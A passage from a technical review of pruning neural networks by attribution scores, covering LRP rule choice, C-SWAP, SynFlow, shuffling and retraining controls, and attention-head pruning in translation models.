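| VGG-16, Scene 15, 55% | 88.6 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 84.0 | 4.66 | 6.94 |
| VGG-16, 102 kinds of flower, 70% | 82.3 | 71.8 | 72.1 | 74.6 | 2.38 | 4.50 |
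| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, 30% | 91.0 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 93.4 | 8.14 | 9.93 |

LRP clearly outperforms the other criteria on ResNet-50 and has a smaller lead on VGG-16. On CIFAR-10 the criteria are practically tied, and with AlexNet weight size scored slightly higher than LRP, 90.0% against 89.9%. Yeom and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10's low-resolution images leave many filters for fine detail unused, so every criterion can find filters that are harmless to remove.

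The last two columns weaken the case for using LRP to save computation. At the same number of filters, the flower classifier pruned by LRP is 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the one pruned by the first-order score, but needs almost twice as many operations. LRP removes more filters near the output, where the layers are wide and the feature maps small, and keeps those near the input, which run over many more positions. Someone who wants a faster network would need to compare the criteria at equal numbers of operations, and the first-order score might then do better.

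LRP had its largest lead over the other criteria when Yeom and colleagues did not retrain the pruned networks. They restricted ImageNet classifiers to three randomly chosen classes, scored the filters on ten images per class, and averaged the results over 20 such selections. LRP's largest leads over the first-order score were 9.6 percentage points on VGG-16, 61.8 on ResNet-18 and 51.8 on ResNet-50. Its largest leads over weight size were 27.1, 48.3 and 30.2 points. In another test, they reduced the classifiers to telling cats from dogs, again using ten images of each. Accuracy stayed close to 100% with LRP but fell sharply with the other criteria. But in two of the 20 runs on VGG-16, accuracy dropped when about half the filters had been removed, then recovered as more were removed. Yeom and colleagues investigated this and found no explanation.

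Retraining thus hides much of the difference between criteria, and Hatefi and colleagues continued the work without it.

### Choosing the rule by its pruning results

Hatefi and colleagues optimized the choice of LRP rule. They divided each network into four parts, from the layers near the input to the final classification layers, and allowed a different rule in each. For vision transformers, they also varied how relevance passes through the attention calculation, using rules from earlier work on transformers, some of it their own. Another option was whether to rank components by their signed scores or by the scores' absolute values.

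They searched for the combination with the highest average accuracy on validation images across 20 pruning rates from 0% to 95%. The task was again to distinguish three ImageNet classes without retraining, with ten reference images per class and 20 random seeds. The next table shows what percentage of components they could remove while keeping 95% of the original accuracy. The figures have a margin of about 3 points.

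| Components | Tuned LRP | LRP rules chosen for explaining inputs | Positive-only rule of 2019 | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, filters | 26 | 23 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| ResNet-18, filters | 41 | 40 | 18 | 20 | 5 |
| ResNet-50, filters | 45 | 45 | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| Vision transformer, neurons | 57 | 51 | 48 | 33 | 26 |
| Vision transformer, attention heads | 66 | 51 | 44 | 39 | 47 |

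An appendix swaps the tuned figures for the transformer, listing 57% for heads and 66% for neurons, so one of the two tables contains a mistake. The comparison with random removal has the same result with either set of figures.

The positive-only rule did much better than random removal on filters, but no better on attention heads (44% against 47% for random removal, a difference within the margin of error). In a test with corgi photographs, pruning heads by this rule changed the network's explanation maps and lowered its confidence sooner than random pruning did.

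All these rates depend on the task being narrow. When the networks distinguished all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Hatefi and colleagues could remove only a few percent of the filters from ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and about 20% of the components from the vision transformer, before accuracy fell. In the narrow task, the scores mostly identify filters that the three classes do not need, and many of these are necessary for the other 997.

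For all the convolutional networks, using the basic rule in every layer and ranking components by absolute score was the best or nearly the best choice. Absolute scores matter because components with negative scores also affect the output. For example, a neuron might have contributions of 3, −1 and 0.2, which sum to 2.2. Ranking by signed score removes the −1 first and raises the sum to 3.2, while ranking by absolute score removes the 0.2 first and lowers the sum only to 2.0. The positive-only rule gives the −1 a score of zero, so it would also remove this input first. In VGG-16, the choice between signed and absolute scores affected the result more than the choice of rule in any part of the network.

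On VGG-16, the basic LRP rule is gradient times activation, yet Yeom and colleagues found the first-order score, which is also gradient times activation, much weaker than LRP. One difference is that the first-order score uses the gradient of the error. This gradient is close to zero for images that the network classifies with near certainty, so a few difficult reference images dominate the ranking. Mozer and Smolensky had met the same problem with the squared error. This problem would explain why the choice of neurons in the toy networks varied so much with the reference points, but neither group compared the two versions directly.

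Integrated gradients also did worse than their theory suggests, allowing only 7% of VGG-16's filters to be removed, compared with 26% for the basic rule. Noisy gradients, which researchers often blame when such methods fail in deep networks, can't be the whole reason here, because the basic rule depends on a single gradient in the same network.

### Explaining inputs and scoring components

The basic rule works well for pruning but produces poor maps of pixel relevance. Hatefi and colleagues note that it gives pixels noisy scores in deep networks, and they offer two reasons why filter scores are less noisy. Noise builds up as relevance propagates back to the input, so intermediate layers have less of it, and summing over a filter's positions cancels some of the rest. If a filter has relevance 5, −4, 3 and −2 at four positions, a map of these values looks erratic, but their total of 2 may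 still be reliable.

The positive-only rule, by contrast, produces clean maps, which is one reason for its popularity. But Sixt and colleagues showed that in deep networks these maps hardly depend on the class they are supposed to explain. For one photograph, VGG-16's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. The maps also stayed nearly the same when the researchers replaced the weights of the network's later layers with random numbers, although those layers determine the network's answer.

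The cause is repeated averaging of positive numbers. Suppose every layer of a network has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. An explanation of class A starts with relevance (1, 0) and one of class B with (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), after two (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), and after five the two explanations agree to three decimal places. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any long sequence of such non-negative steps ends in the same pattern from any starting point.

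Negative shares of relevance keep the scores for different classes apart. If each neuron passes 150% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and −50% to the other, the total is still conserved, but after five layers the scores are (16.5, −15.5) for one class and (−15.5, 16.5) for the other. A small error at the start would be amplified in the same way, and this instability makes maps from the basic rule noisy.

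*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that positive-only maps look convincing because the backward signal comes to align with the input itself. Such a map can be insensitive to the network's parameters and still mark regions whose removal changes the answer, because those regions usually contain the object. Anyone who judges the map by eye, or by covering parts of the image, can therefore overestimate how much it reveals about the network.

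For pruning, the loss of class information should matter most near the input, because scores pass through the most steps to reach those filters. This may partly explain why the positive-only rule did so much worse than the basic rule when the task was to keep the filters in ResNet-18 for three particular classes.

In the vision transformer, the best rules for explaining inputs and for pruning were different. A combination that earlier research had recommended for faithful maps of this model allowed the removal of 51% of the attention heads, not clearly more than the 47% at random, while the basic rule allowed 64%. When Hatefi and colleagues used the combination that pruned best to explain about 1,000 ImageNet images, it gave noisier maps than the recommended one and did worse when they perturbed pixels in the order of their scores. Faithful scores for pixels therefore don't guarantee faithful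 scores for heads. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also points out that, depending on the rule, LRP can give relevance to an input that has no effect on the output.

### Can pruning test an explanation?

Hatefi and colleagues regard pruning as a way to test whether explanations of a network's internal components are faithful. Researchers commonly test pixel scores by deleting pixels and recording the change in the output, and pruning does the same with filters or heads. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) also describes LRP's scores for intermediate neurons as faithful, and says that computing the pixel map produces them without extra computation. An advantage of the pruning test is that it needs no human judgment about what a good explanation looks like. It can also reveal a method's failures, as the results for attention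 heads show.

Hatefi and colleagues selected the tuned rules because networks pruned with them were accurate. The accuracy of those networks therefore shows that the search worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the scores reflect how the network reaches its answers. Such a search could also select a score with no explanatory value if that score happened to rank dispensable components low.

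This objection is weak for convolutional networks, because the search contributed little to their results. The untuned combination in the table used the positive-only rule for the final classification layers and the basic rule everywhere else. An earlier study, which shared two authors with this one, had proposed it for explaining images. It allowed the removal of 40% of the filters in ResNet-18, against 41% for the tuned version and 5% at random. It wasn't chosen using pruning results, so its success is fair evidence that the scores identify filters that the task doesn't need. The objection is stronger for the transformer's neurons, where the tuned combination used a different rule in almost every part of the network and reached 57%, compared with 49% for the basic rule throughout. Even there, 49% is well above the 26% at random, and the basic rule had already worked on other networks.

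Even with better experimental design, the evidence would also be limited because keeping accuracy high only requires a ranking that puts dispensable filters at the bottom. The order at the top and the division of credit between two filters that both stay hardly matter. The maps of the pruned networks add less evidence than they seem to. Hatefi and colleagues found that, as they removed attention heads, the change in the corgi maps correlated at 0.99 with the loss of confidence, so the maps carry nearly the same information as the output.

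### Medical images and object detection

Later applications have mostly tested whether attribution-based pruning is useful, and their comparisons are weaker than those in earlier work. Malik, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis*, pruned three types of network on four collections of medical images, including X-rays and ultrasound scans. They scored neurons on ten images per class with LRP, integrated gradients and DL-Backtrace, a method from their own company. Removing 30% of the neurons lowered accuracy by an average of about 2 percentage points with LRP, 3 with integrated gradients and 6 with DL-Backtrace. At 50%, the loss was about 20 points with LRP and 22 to 26 with the other two, and at 70% it was between 37 and 40 points with all three.

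The losses varied widely between networks. At 50% pruning, the standard deviation is greater than the average loss, and Malik and colleagues report that some vision transformers withstood the removal of 85% of their neurons with little damage. They report no results for removing neurons at random or by weight size, so we can't tell from their results how much of this robustness is due to the scores. They also conclude that the choice of reference images matters significantly and that images picked from different clusters work best. For LRP at 30%, however, the loss was 1.8 points with clustered images and 1.6 with randomly chosen ones.

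Shukla and Tapas (2026), in *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection*, compared pruning by attribution with pruning by weight size. For attribution, they scored whole layers by the absolute value of gradient times activation rather than by LRP, and set the weights of the lowest 5% of layers to zero, without retraining. In their measurements, pruning by weight size preserved more accuracy on four of the five detectors in the main comparison. On Faster R-CNN, for example, the detection score was 0.152 before pruning, 0.155 after pruning by weight size and 0.148 after pruning by attribution. Attribution did better only on RetinaNet, where it scored 0.151 and weight size scored 0.149.

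Shukla and Tapas emphasize speed instead. Their method sped up ShuffleNetV2 by 10%, whereas pruning by weight size slowed it by 14%. But they acknowledge that a layer full of zeros still requires the same calculations. Both methods also appeared to double the speed of MobileNetV2. These changes in speed probably depend more on the hardware and the measurement than on which layers were pruned.

They found that the two criteria often disagreed about which layers were least important, and took this as a sign that weight size misses functional importance, especially in early layers. The way they add up the scores suggests a simpler reason. The weight criterion sums over all the weights in a layer, while the attribution criterion sums over all its activations. An early convolutional layer has few weights but produces large feature maps, so it will tend to rank low by weight size and high by attribution,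 even if the network does not depend on it much.

### Are pruned networks easier to understand?

Malik and colleagues describe their pruned networks as more transparent, but measured accuracy, not transparency. It is natural to expect a network with fewer parts to be easier to understand, and Mozer and Smolensky had pruned small networks for this purpose. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested this expectation on DeiT-III, a vision transformer for ImageNet. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the individual weights, ranked by size or by Wanda, a criterion that multiplies a weight's size by the norm of the activations it receives. Neither criterion is an attribution method in the sense that LRP is, so the results concern pruning in general.

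The weights became more orderly as Wanda removed more of them. Zhang measured how cleanly the weights divide the neurons into closely connected groups, compared with the same weights in shuffled positions. This measure rose from 0.27 in the intact network to 0.54 after Wanda removed 70% of the weights, and to 1.03 at 90%.

To test whether the computation had also become simpler, Zhang searched for the circuit behind each of 100 classes, holding every node outside it at its average activation. A node is one activation or one part of an attention head, and the network has 74,160 of them. Because a circuit can always be smaller if it is less accurate, Zhang trimmed the circuits of all the networks until they reproduced their own network's decisions equally well. The average circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes in the intact network and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the networks pruned with Wanda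 and then retrained.

The pruned circuits contain three to nine times fewer weights because pruning removed weights throughout the network. They are not simpler relative to the network, since they hold at least as large a share of the remaining weights as they did before pruning. The circuits of different classes also overlap as much as before. Earlier studies of pruned image classifiers found that their individual units were no easier to interpret either.

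Technical choices can reverse the apparent result. When a search switches off many nodes, the network's normalization layers amplify the rest, which lets a small circuit compensate for what is missing. Zhang limited this effect. Without the limit, some pruned networks appeared to have smaller circuits than the intact network. Retraining can also confuse the comparison. In the last block of the intact network, the neurons most important for a class separated its images from others with a score of 0.853, where 0.5 is chance. Retraining alone lowered the score to 0.773, and pruning to 70% followed by retraining lowered it to 0.791, so retraining can account for the drop.

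These results apply to removing single weights, which leaves every node in place. Removing whole filters or heads might simplify a network more, and so might training it with few weights from the start. Zhang cites language models trained this way, whose circuits for simple tasks had about 16 times fewer connections than those of ordinary models.

Zhang also used pruning to check the circuits. Zhang removed 70% of the weights with Wanda, did not retrain the network, and then restored only the removed weights that lay inside one class's circuit, as found in the intact network. Pruning had lowered accuracy on the class "American alligator" from 92% to 48%, and restoring these weights returned it to 92%. Over all 100 classes, restoring the weights in each class's circuit reversed 93% of the drop in the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights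 from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes reversed at most 42%.

Zhang then chose the weights to restore by class-specific importance scores, one based on Wanda and four on gradients. Restoring the weights chosen by the best score undid 65% of the damage, while restoring the same number of weights from the class's own circuit undid 95%. Finding a circuit requires a separate optimization for every class, whereas computing a gradient score takes little more than a backward pass. Ranking weights by these scores identified many of the weights that a class depends on, but missed a substantial part of what a search for weights that are sufficient together could find.

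## Random pruning, shuffled scores and repeated scoring as controls

A pruned network can stay accurate even when the scores are poor, because it had redundant parts or was trained further after pruning. The pruning method may also simply have removed a suitable number of parts from each layer. To test whether the scores mattered, researchers run control experiments in which they replace the scores with something uninformative and check whether the result changes.

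In *C-SWAP*, Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025) compared explanation methods with random pruning on four image classifiers, without retraining. They pruned ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50, the small network MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer on ten ImageNet classes. They scored each method by the area under its curve of accuracy against the percentage of parameters removed. Perfect accuracy throughout would score 100, and random guessing among ten classes would score about 10. A network that stays at 90% accuracy until half its parameters are removed, then drops to chance, would score 50.

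| Criterion | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 25.0 | 30.8 | 19.8 | 34.2 |
| Weight size | 26.0 | 24.0 | 26.3 | 40.1 |
| LRP | 65.6 | 18.2 | – | 36.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 64.1 | 21.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 65.5 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 44.0 |
| Conductance | 61.5 | 22.4 | 27.1 | 48.1 |
| Internal influence | 55.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 | 49.3 |
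| Causal score, fixed ranking | 49.5 | 42.3 | 28.7 | 38.5 |
| Causal score, recomputed during pruning (C-SWAP) | 72.1 | 80.3 | 49.4 | 68.1 |

DeepLIFT, a method from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each activation with its value on a reference input. Bauvin and colleagues, who ran the comparison, also devised the score used in the last two rows, which performed best.

On ResNet-50, random removal beat every explanation method except the paper's own. The gap between random removal and LRP is far larger than the variation between the five runs. On ResNet-18, the same methods scored more than twice as high as random removal, so a method's success on one network doesn't reliably predict how it will do on another.

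The ResNet-50 result is hard to reconcile with the tests by Hatefi and colleagues, where LRP far outperformed random removal on the same network. Bauvin and colleagues cite that paper for the LRP criterion but do not state which rules they used, so they may not have used the tuned ones. They also deleted filters from the network, while Hatefi and colleagues masked them. ResNets have shortcuts that add the output of one layer to that of a later one, and a filter whose output feeds a shortcut can only be deleted together with its counterparts in the connected layers. A low score for one filter doesn't show that the whole group is dispensable. Bauvin and colleagues also suggest that some methods produce scores too specific to one class to rank neurons for a whole task, but they did not test this separately.

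### How C-SWAP classifies neurons

C-SWAP tests a neuron (in a convolutional network, a filter) by cutting its outgoing connections. It compares the probability σ that the network gives to the correct class before the cut with the probability σ* after it, and averages the relative change over all reference samples:

ξ = average of (σ* − σ)/σ

If cutting a neuron lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6 on one image and raises it from 0.5 to 0.55 on another, the relative changes are −0.25 and +0.10, and ξ is their average, −0.075. A negative ξ means the neuron helps.

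The average alone doesn't show whether the effect is more than noise. C-SWAP therefore runs a paired t-test for each class on 128 images. The test compares the two probabilities image by image, and the effect counts as significant if a difference this consistent would arise less than 5% of the time from a neuron with no effect. The results sort neurons into three classes:

- A *neutral* neuron has no significant effect on any class.
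- A *critical* neuron has a significant effect on at least one class, and ξ is negative.
- A *detrimental* neuron has a significant effect on at least one class, and ξ is positive.

Testing each class separately protects neurons that matter for only one class. When Bauvin and colleagues pooled all classes in a single test on ResNet-50, the method removed too many neurons. But separate tests also produce many false alarms. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, a neuron that has no effect has about a 40% chance of a significant result in at least one of them.

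"Critical" is also a stronger word than the test justifies, because a tiny effect can be significant if it is consistent. C-SWAP classified 65% of the neurons in ResNet-50 as critical, 27% as neutral and 7% as detrimental. The critical share was 45% in the vision transformer and 76% in ResNet-18. These figures show how many neurons had a detectable benefit when tested, which is different from how many the network needs.

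### Fixed and repeated scoring

C-SWAP works from the output layer back towards the input and removes each neutral or detrimental neuron as soon as it finds one. It then tests the next neuron in the remaining network. The fixed version tests and ranks all neurons in the intact network before removing any. Switching from the fixed version to C-SWAP raised the area on ResNet-50 from 42.3 to 80.3, and by 21 to 30 points on the other networks.

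This is probably because a fixed ranking deletes both of two interchangeable neurons, as in the three-unit example, whereas C-SWAP removes the first, then tests the second and keeps it.

Bauvin and colleagues compare using a fixed ranking to choosing every direction of a descent at the starting point. The most careful procedure would rescore all neurons after every removal, but it is too slow to be practical. ResNet-50 has 19,008 neurons to test, and each test took about 1.5 seconds on one graphics processor, so removing just 1,000 neurons would take more than 300 days. C-SWAP tests each neuron only once and finished in under eight hours. To prune further, it removes critical neurons in the order of their existing scores, so it too relies on outdated scores at high sparsity. Bauvin and colleagues state that C-SWAP needs no more computation than other explanation-based rankings. This is true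 of rankings that ablate neurons individually, but gradient methods score all neurons in a single backward pass.

On ResNet-50, updating the score mattered more than which score was used. The fixed rankings ranged from 18.2 to 42.3, and updating added another 38 points. ResNet-18 was an exception, because a fixed ranking by LRP came within seven points of C-SWAP and scored far above the fixed causal ranking.

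Repeated scoring is not enough by itself, however. Bauvin and colleagues also adapted a method for finding circuits, which likewise tests each neuron in the network as pruned so far. It scored 24.6 on ResNet-50 and 17.3 on MobileNetV2, both below random removal. This method removes a neuron if doing so increases the divergence between the original and pruned networks' output probabilities by less than 0.0575, a threshold taken from the circuit research. These small increases can add up. A hundred removals that each add 0.05 bring the divergence to 5, and the pruned network could then give a probability of 0.7% to a class the original was certain of. C-SWAP is stricter and keeps any neuron whose removal causes a detectable loss.

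The comparison lacks a control that would separate the effect of the causal score from the effect of recomputing it during pruning. Bauvin and colleagues did not recompute LRP or integrated gradients, which might also have improved greatly, so the 80.3 can't be credited to the causal score alone.

The surviving neurons do not explain the original network. When Bauvin and colleagues tested the neurons within each layer of ResNet-50 in random order, the accuracy curve hardly changed. Several different selections of neurons therefore probably work equally well, as in the toy networks of Yeom and colleagues.

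More recent work on language models shows that a ranking becomes more outdated as more of the network is pruned. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) pruned attention heads and internal channels from Llama models, using the size of weight times gradient as the score. When they scored the surviving parts again, the rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.95 to 0.98 after 10% pruning and 0.69 to 0.77 after 50%. Parts near the top and bottom of the ranking mostly stayed there, while those in the middle moved. Salim and colleagues suggest that this could explain why pruning in stages works better than pruning all at once, though they did not compare the two. The correlation may also understate how much the ranking changes, because it includes only surviving parts. When two parts are interchangeable, removing one can raise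 the other's score, but the correlation misses this change if a fixed ranking has already removed both.

### Layer collapse and SynFlow

Pruning by a fixed ranking can also fail by removing too many weights from one layer. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) studied the extreme case, called layer collapse, in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*. In layer collapse, a method removes every weight in one layer when it could still remove weights from others. No signal can then pass through that layer, so the network cannot be trained.

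Tanaka and colleagues traced the problem to a conservation law. It applies to any score that multiplies a weight by the gradient of some function of the network's output with respect to that weight. In a network with ReLU or similar units, the scores of the weights entering a hidden neuron have the same sum as the scores of those leaving it. In a simple network without constant terms, every layer therefore has the same total score. They cite the original LRP paper and the pruning work of Yeom and colleagues for similar laws.

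As with LRP, conserved scores are lower on average in large layers. Suppose one layer has 100 weights and another has 10. Within each layer, the scores are equal and add up to 1. A method that scores the weights once and removes 100 of the 110 will delete the entire large layer. If it rescores them as it goes, the remaining weights of the large layer share the same total of 1, so their scores rise. When ten are left, each has a score of 0.1, the same as the weights in the small layer. Tanaka and colleagues proved that positive, conserved scores avoid layer collapse whenever it is avoidable, as long as the method rescores often enough and removes little at each step.

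They used this result to design SynFlow, which prunes a network before training, while its weights are still random. SynFlow replaces all weights with their absolute values, feeds in an input of all ones, and adds up the outputs to give a total R. The score of a weight is its absolute value times the gradient of R. In a fully connected network, you can get the same score by multiplying the absolute weights along each path through the weight and adding up the products. A path with weights 0.5, −2 and 0.1, for example, contributes 0.1. SynFlow scores the weights 100 times and removes some each time.

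SynFlow uses no training images and prunes an untrained network, which has not yet learned anything that a score could explain. Across 12 combinations of network and image collection, it still did better than SNIP and GraSP, two methods that use training data, when fewer than about 3% of the weights remained. It was competitive with them when more remained. SNIP ranks weights by the size of the product of the weight and the gradient of the error, which is the first-order criterion applied to an untrained network. GraSP estimates how removing each weight would affect the gradients available for training.

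Conservation therefore does not show that a score reflects what a network has learned. It may also be another reason why fixed rankings did poorly on ResNet-50 in the C-SWAP comparison. Pruning by conserved scores may have emptied the wide layers, whereas random pruning removes roughly the same share of neurons from every layer. One could check this by removing neurons at random while matching the number that LRP removes from each layer.

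### Shuffling the scores within layers

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, used random shuffling as a control for methods that prune before training. They chose which weights to remove using SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow or weight size, then randomly shuffled the choice within each layer, keeping the number removed from each layer the same. After full training, the shuffled networks were as accurate as the originals or more so. Drawing new random starting values for the remaining weights made no difference to accuracy.

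These methods thus contribute only the share of weights to keep in each layer. Pruning by weight size is an example. Before training, the typical size of a layer's weights depends only on the formula that generates them, which usually gives smaller weights to wider layers. When Frankle and colleagues gave all layers the same spread of values, pruning by weight size became no better than random pruning.

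They also reversed the rankings, removing the weights that were supposed to matter most. Accuracy fell when the rankings came from weight size, SNIP or SynFlow. This is compatible with the shuffling result, because reversing a ranking also changes how many weights each layer loses. With GraSP, accuracy stayed the same, which casts doubt on the reasoning behind its score.

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) independently reached the same conclusion in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*. They also gave the pruning methods images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on the correct data, and accuracy did not fall. Next, they replaced the scores with a simple formula that keeps a smaller share of weights in deeper layers, and chose the weights at random. With 98% of the weights removed from ResNet-32, this method reached 89.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with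 89.2% for GraSP and 87.9% for SNIP. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, it reached 43.9%, compared with 39.4% for GraSP and 32.1% for SNIP. With 90% of the weights removed, GraSP was about one point ahead on Tiny ImageNet.

In *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, Singh and Liu (2021) looked for the cause of this immunity in each layer's statistics. They found that shuffling or redrawing the weights hardly changes the distribution of the weights left after pruning, so training starts from nearly the same conditions.

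These findings do not hold for trained networks, where individual weights have acquired particular functions. Frankle and colleagues found that shuffling lowers accuracy when they prune by weight size after training, and that SNIP and SynFlow also become sensitive to shuffling once training is under way. Su and colleagues report a similar result when they prune a trained ResNet-32 by weight size and then train it further. At 90% sparsity, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.1%, but fell to 92.4% when they shuffled the surviving values within each layer before the further training. The shuffling test can therefore distinguish informative scores from uninformative ones.

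At least one newer method for pruning at the start of training passes the shuffling test. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes a search that learns the probability of keeping each weight. On ResNet-20, its selections gave higher accuracy than shuffled or reversed versions, especially at high sparsity. In a comparison on VGG-16, most methods kept similar fractions of the weights in each layer, which suggests that the new method's advantage comes from the individual weights it selects.

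Shuffling is just as easy to apply to explanation scores in a trained network, with or without retraining. If LRP did no better than its shuffled version, its advantage over random removal would come from the share it removes from each layer. Hatefi et al. and Bauvin et al. compared their criteria with random removal but not with a shuffled ranking, so their results do not separate the effect of these shares from that of the ranking within each layer.

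### Training the pruned network from scratch

An older control discards the surviving weights. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, took the architectures produced by various pruning methods, gave them new random weights and trained them from scratch. They used two training budgets, one with as many passes through the data as the large network had received, and a longer one to compensate for the smaller amount of computation per pass in a small network.

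For methods that remove whole filters or larger units, the networks trained from scratch generally matched or outperformed those that kept their weights and were fine-tuned. For example, VGG-11 had 70.8% accuracy on ImageNet before pruning. After a method removed half of its channels, fine-tuning brought accuracy to 68.6%, while training from scratch reached 70.0% with the shorter training budget and 71.2% with the longer one.

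The result most weakens the case for methods in which the engineer decides in advance how many filters each layer loses. The scores then determine only which filters survive, and therefore which weights the small network inherits. If random weights do as well, the scores add nothing to the final accuracy. In methods that compare filters across layers, the scores also shape the architecture, which can be valuable. One such method removed 60% of the channels in VGG-16, keeping all 128 in the fourth layer but only about 48 of 512 in the eleventh. When Liu and colleagues trained both kinds of network from scratch, architectures found this way needed only a fifth of the parameters to match the accuracy of networks pruned equally in every layer. The advantage often disappeared in ResNets, because the method removed similar shares of channels from every layer.

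Removing individual weights gave a different result on ImageNet. With 60% of its weights removed, ResNet-50 reached 76.1% accuracy after fine-tuning but at most 74.9% when trained from scratch.

Later researchers disputed the finding about filters. According to *Dynamical Isometry* (2021), Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned with an unsuitable learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. With a better schedule, pruned ResNet-34 networks outperformed those trained from scratch. Fine-tuning also generally beat training from scratch in the experiments of *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023), by a wide margin on ImageNet. It seems that inherited weights are often useful, but this doesn't show that the scores chose the right filters, since randomly chosen filters would also inherit trained weights. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Mittal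 and co-workers in which removing channels at random worked about as well as various more sophisticated criteria.

Training from scratch and redrawing the starting values make sense as controls only for networks that are trained further after pruning. They show how much of the final accuracy that training could have produced without the scores. They don't apply to C-SWAP or to the experiments of Hatefi and colleagues, which did no training after pruning. Accuracy in those experiments depends directly on which trained components survive.

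Two of the researchers behind the 2018 study repeated the comparison for language models. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the 8-billion-parameter architecture of Llama 3.1 on 200 billion tokens (pieces of text), then used each of six methods to remove about half of it. They trained the pruned models on another 50 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained randomly initialized models of the same size and structure on either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion.

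With 50 billion tokens, the pruned models scored higher than those trained from scratch in every case. Wanda, which removes single weights, averaged 68.1% on eight tests of language understanding, compared with 61.6% from scratch. The lead shrank as more of the model was removed and nearly vanished at 81%. When the models trained from scratch received all 250 billion tokens, the differences became small. Wanda still led by 0.9 points, while a method that removes whole layers trailed by 1.8 points.

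Xu and colleagues' averages partly support their conclusion that only fine-grained pruning passes on knowledge that extra training can't replace. Two methods that remove larger structures also stayed ahead, by 1.4 and 0.6 points, and one variant of SparseGPT, which removes single weights in a regular pattern, fell 0.4 points behind. The comparison also doesn't test the scores themselves, because it has no model that kept a randomly chosen half of the trained weights.

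## Pruning attention heads in translation and BERT models

Researchers can often see where an attention head gets its information and describe the pattern in words. This makes heads useful for testing whether the parts of a network that survive pruning are also parts whose function a person can understand. The main evidence comes from translation models and from BERT, a 2018 language model that engineers fine-tune for tasks such as classifying sentences.

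These models split text into tokens and represent each token as a list of numbers. For every token i, an attention head compares a "query" computed from that token with a "key" computed from each token j, and turns the results into positive weights αᵢⱼ that sum to 1. It outputs the weighted average αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + …, where the "value" vⱼ is the information the head can copy from token j. In "the black cat slept", a head that gives "cat" a weight of 0.9 when processing "slept" brings information about the subject to the verb. The table of weights, called the head's attention pattern, shows where the information comes from, but not what the head copies or how later layers use it.

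### Recognizable roles in a translation model

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French. An encoder processes the English sentence and a decoder generates the translation. The encoder has 48 heads, eight in each of its six layers. The researchers used LRP to measure how much each head contributes to the model's top prediction for the next word. They normalized the scores within each layer, so only scores from the same layer can be compared.

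In each layer, a few heads received much more relevance than the rest. Voita and colleagues examined these most closely and found three roles:

- A *positional* head puts its largest weight on the same neighbor, either the previous or the next token, at least 90% of the time.
- A *syntactic* head points to a grammatically related word, for example from a verb to its subject. Its accuracy must be at least 10% higher than that of a rule that always picks the most common distance for this relation.
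- A *rare-word* head points to the least frequent tokens in the sentence.

In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head for finding a verb's subject was right 77% of the time, compared with 45% for the fixed-distance rule. On WMT, a translation dataset with longer sentences, the figures were 45% and 35%. Every model had a rare-word head in its first layer, and LRP ranked it far above the other heads in that layer. The search for roles concentrated on highly ranked heads, so it may have missed roles played by low-ranked ones.

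To find out whether the remaining heads mattered, Voita and colleagues pruned the encoder by a different method. They multiplied each head's output by a gate gᵢ and continued training to minimize

translation error + λ × Σ P(gᵢ ≠ 0)

During training the gates are random, and the model learns the probability that each one is open. The second term is the expected number of open gates, so a head is kept, roughly speaking, if closing its gate would raise the error by more than λ. A larger λ removes more heads. The researchers froze the decoder so that it couldn't take over the functions of removed heads, but the encoder's weights kept adapting.

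On WMT, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score by 0.15. On subtitles, removing 44 heads lowered it by 0.25. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, and the intact models score about 30 on WMT and 32 on subtitles.

Voita and colleagues used gates, not LRP, to select these heads, so the roles of the remaining heads are a separate finding. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had every role they had identified, and heads with a clear positional or syntactic role were pruned last. Gating thus kept the same kinds of head that had high LRP scores in the intact model. This supports the view that the roles matter for translation, but it doesn't show how well LRP works as a pruning criterion, because the researchers never removed heads by their LRP scores.

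As other heads disappeared, some of the surviving positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that after enough adaptation, the surviving heads no longer correspond one-to-one to heads in the original model. Pruning may have created some of the interpretable roles, since each head in an encoder with very few heads has to do something useful. A survey, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), adds that the importance learned through gates depends on the strength of the penalty and the optimization procedure.

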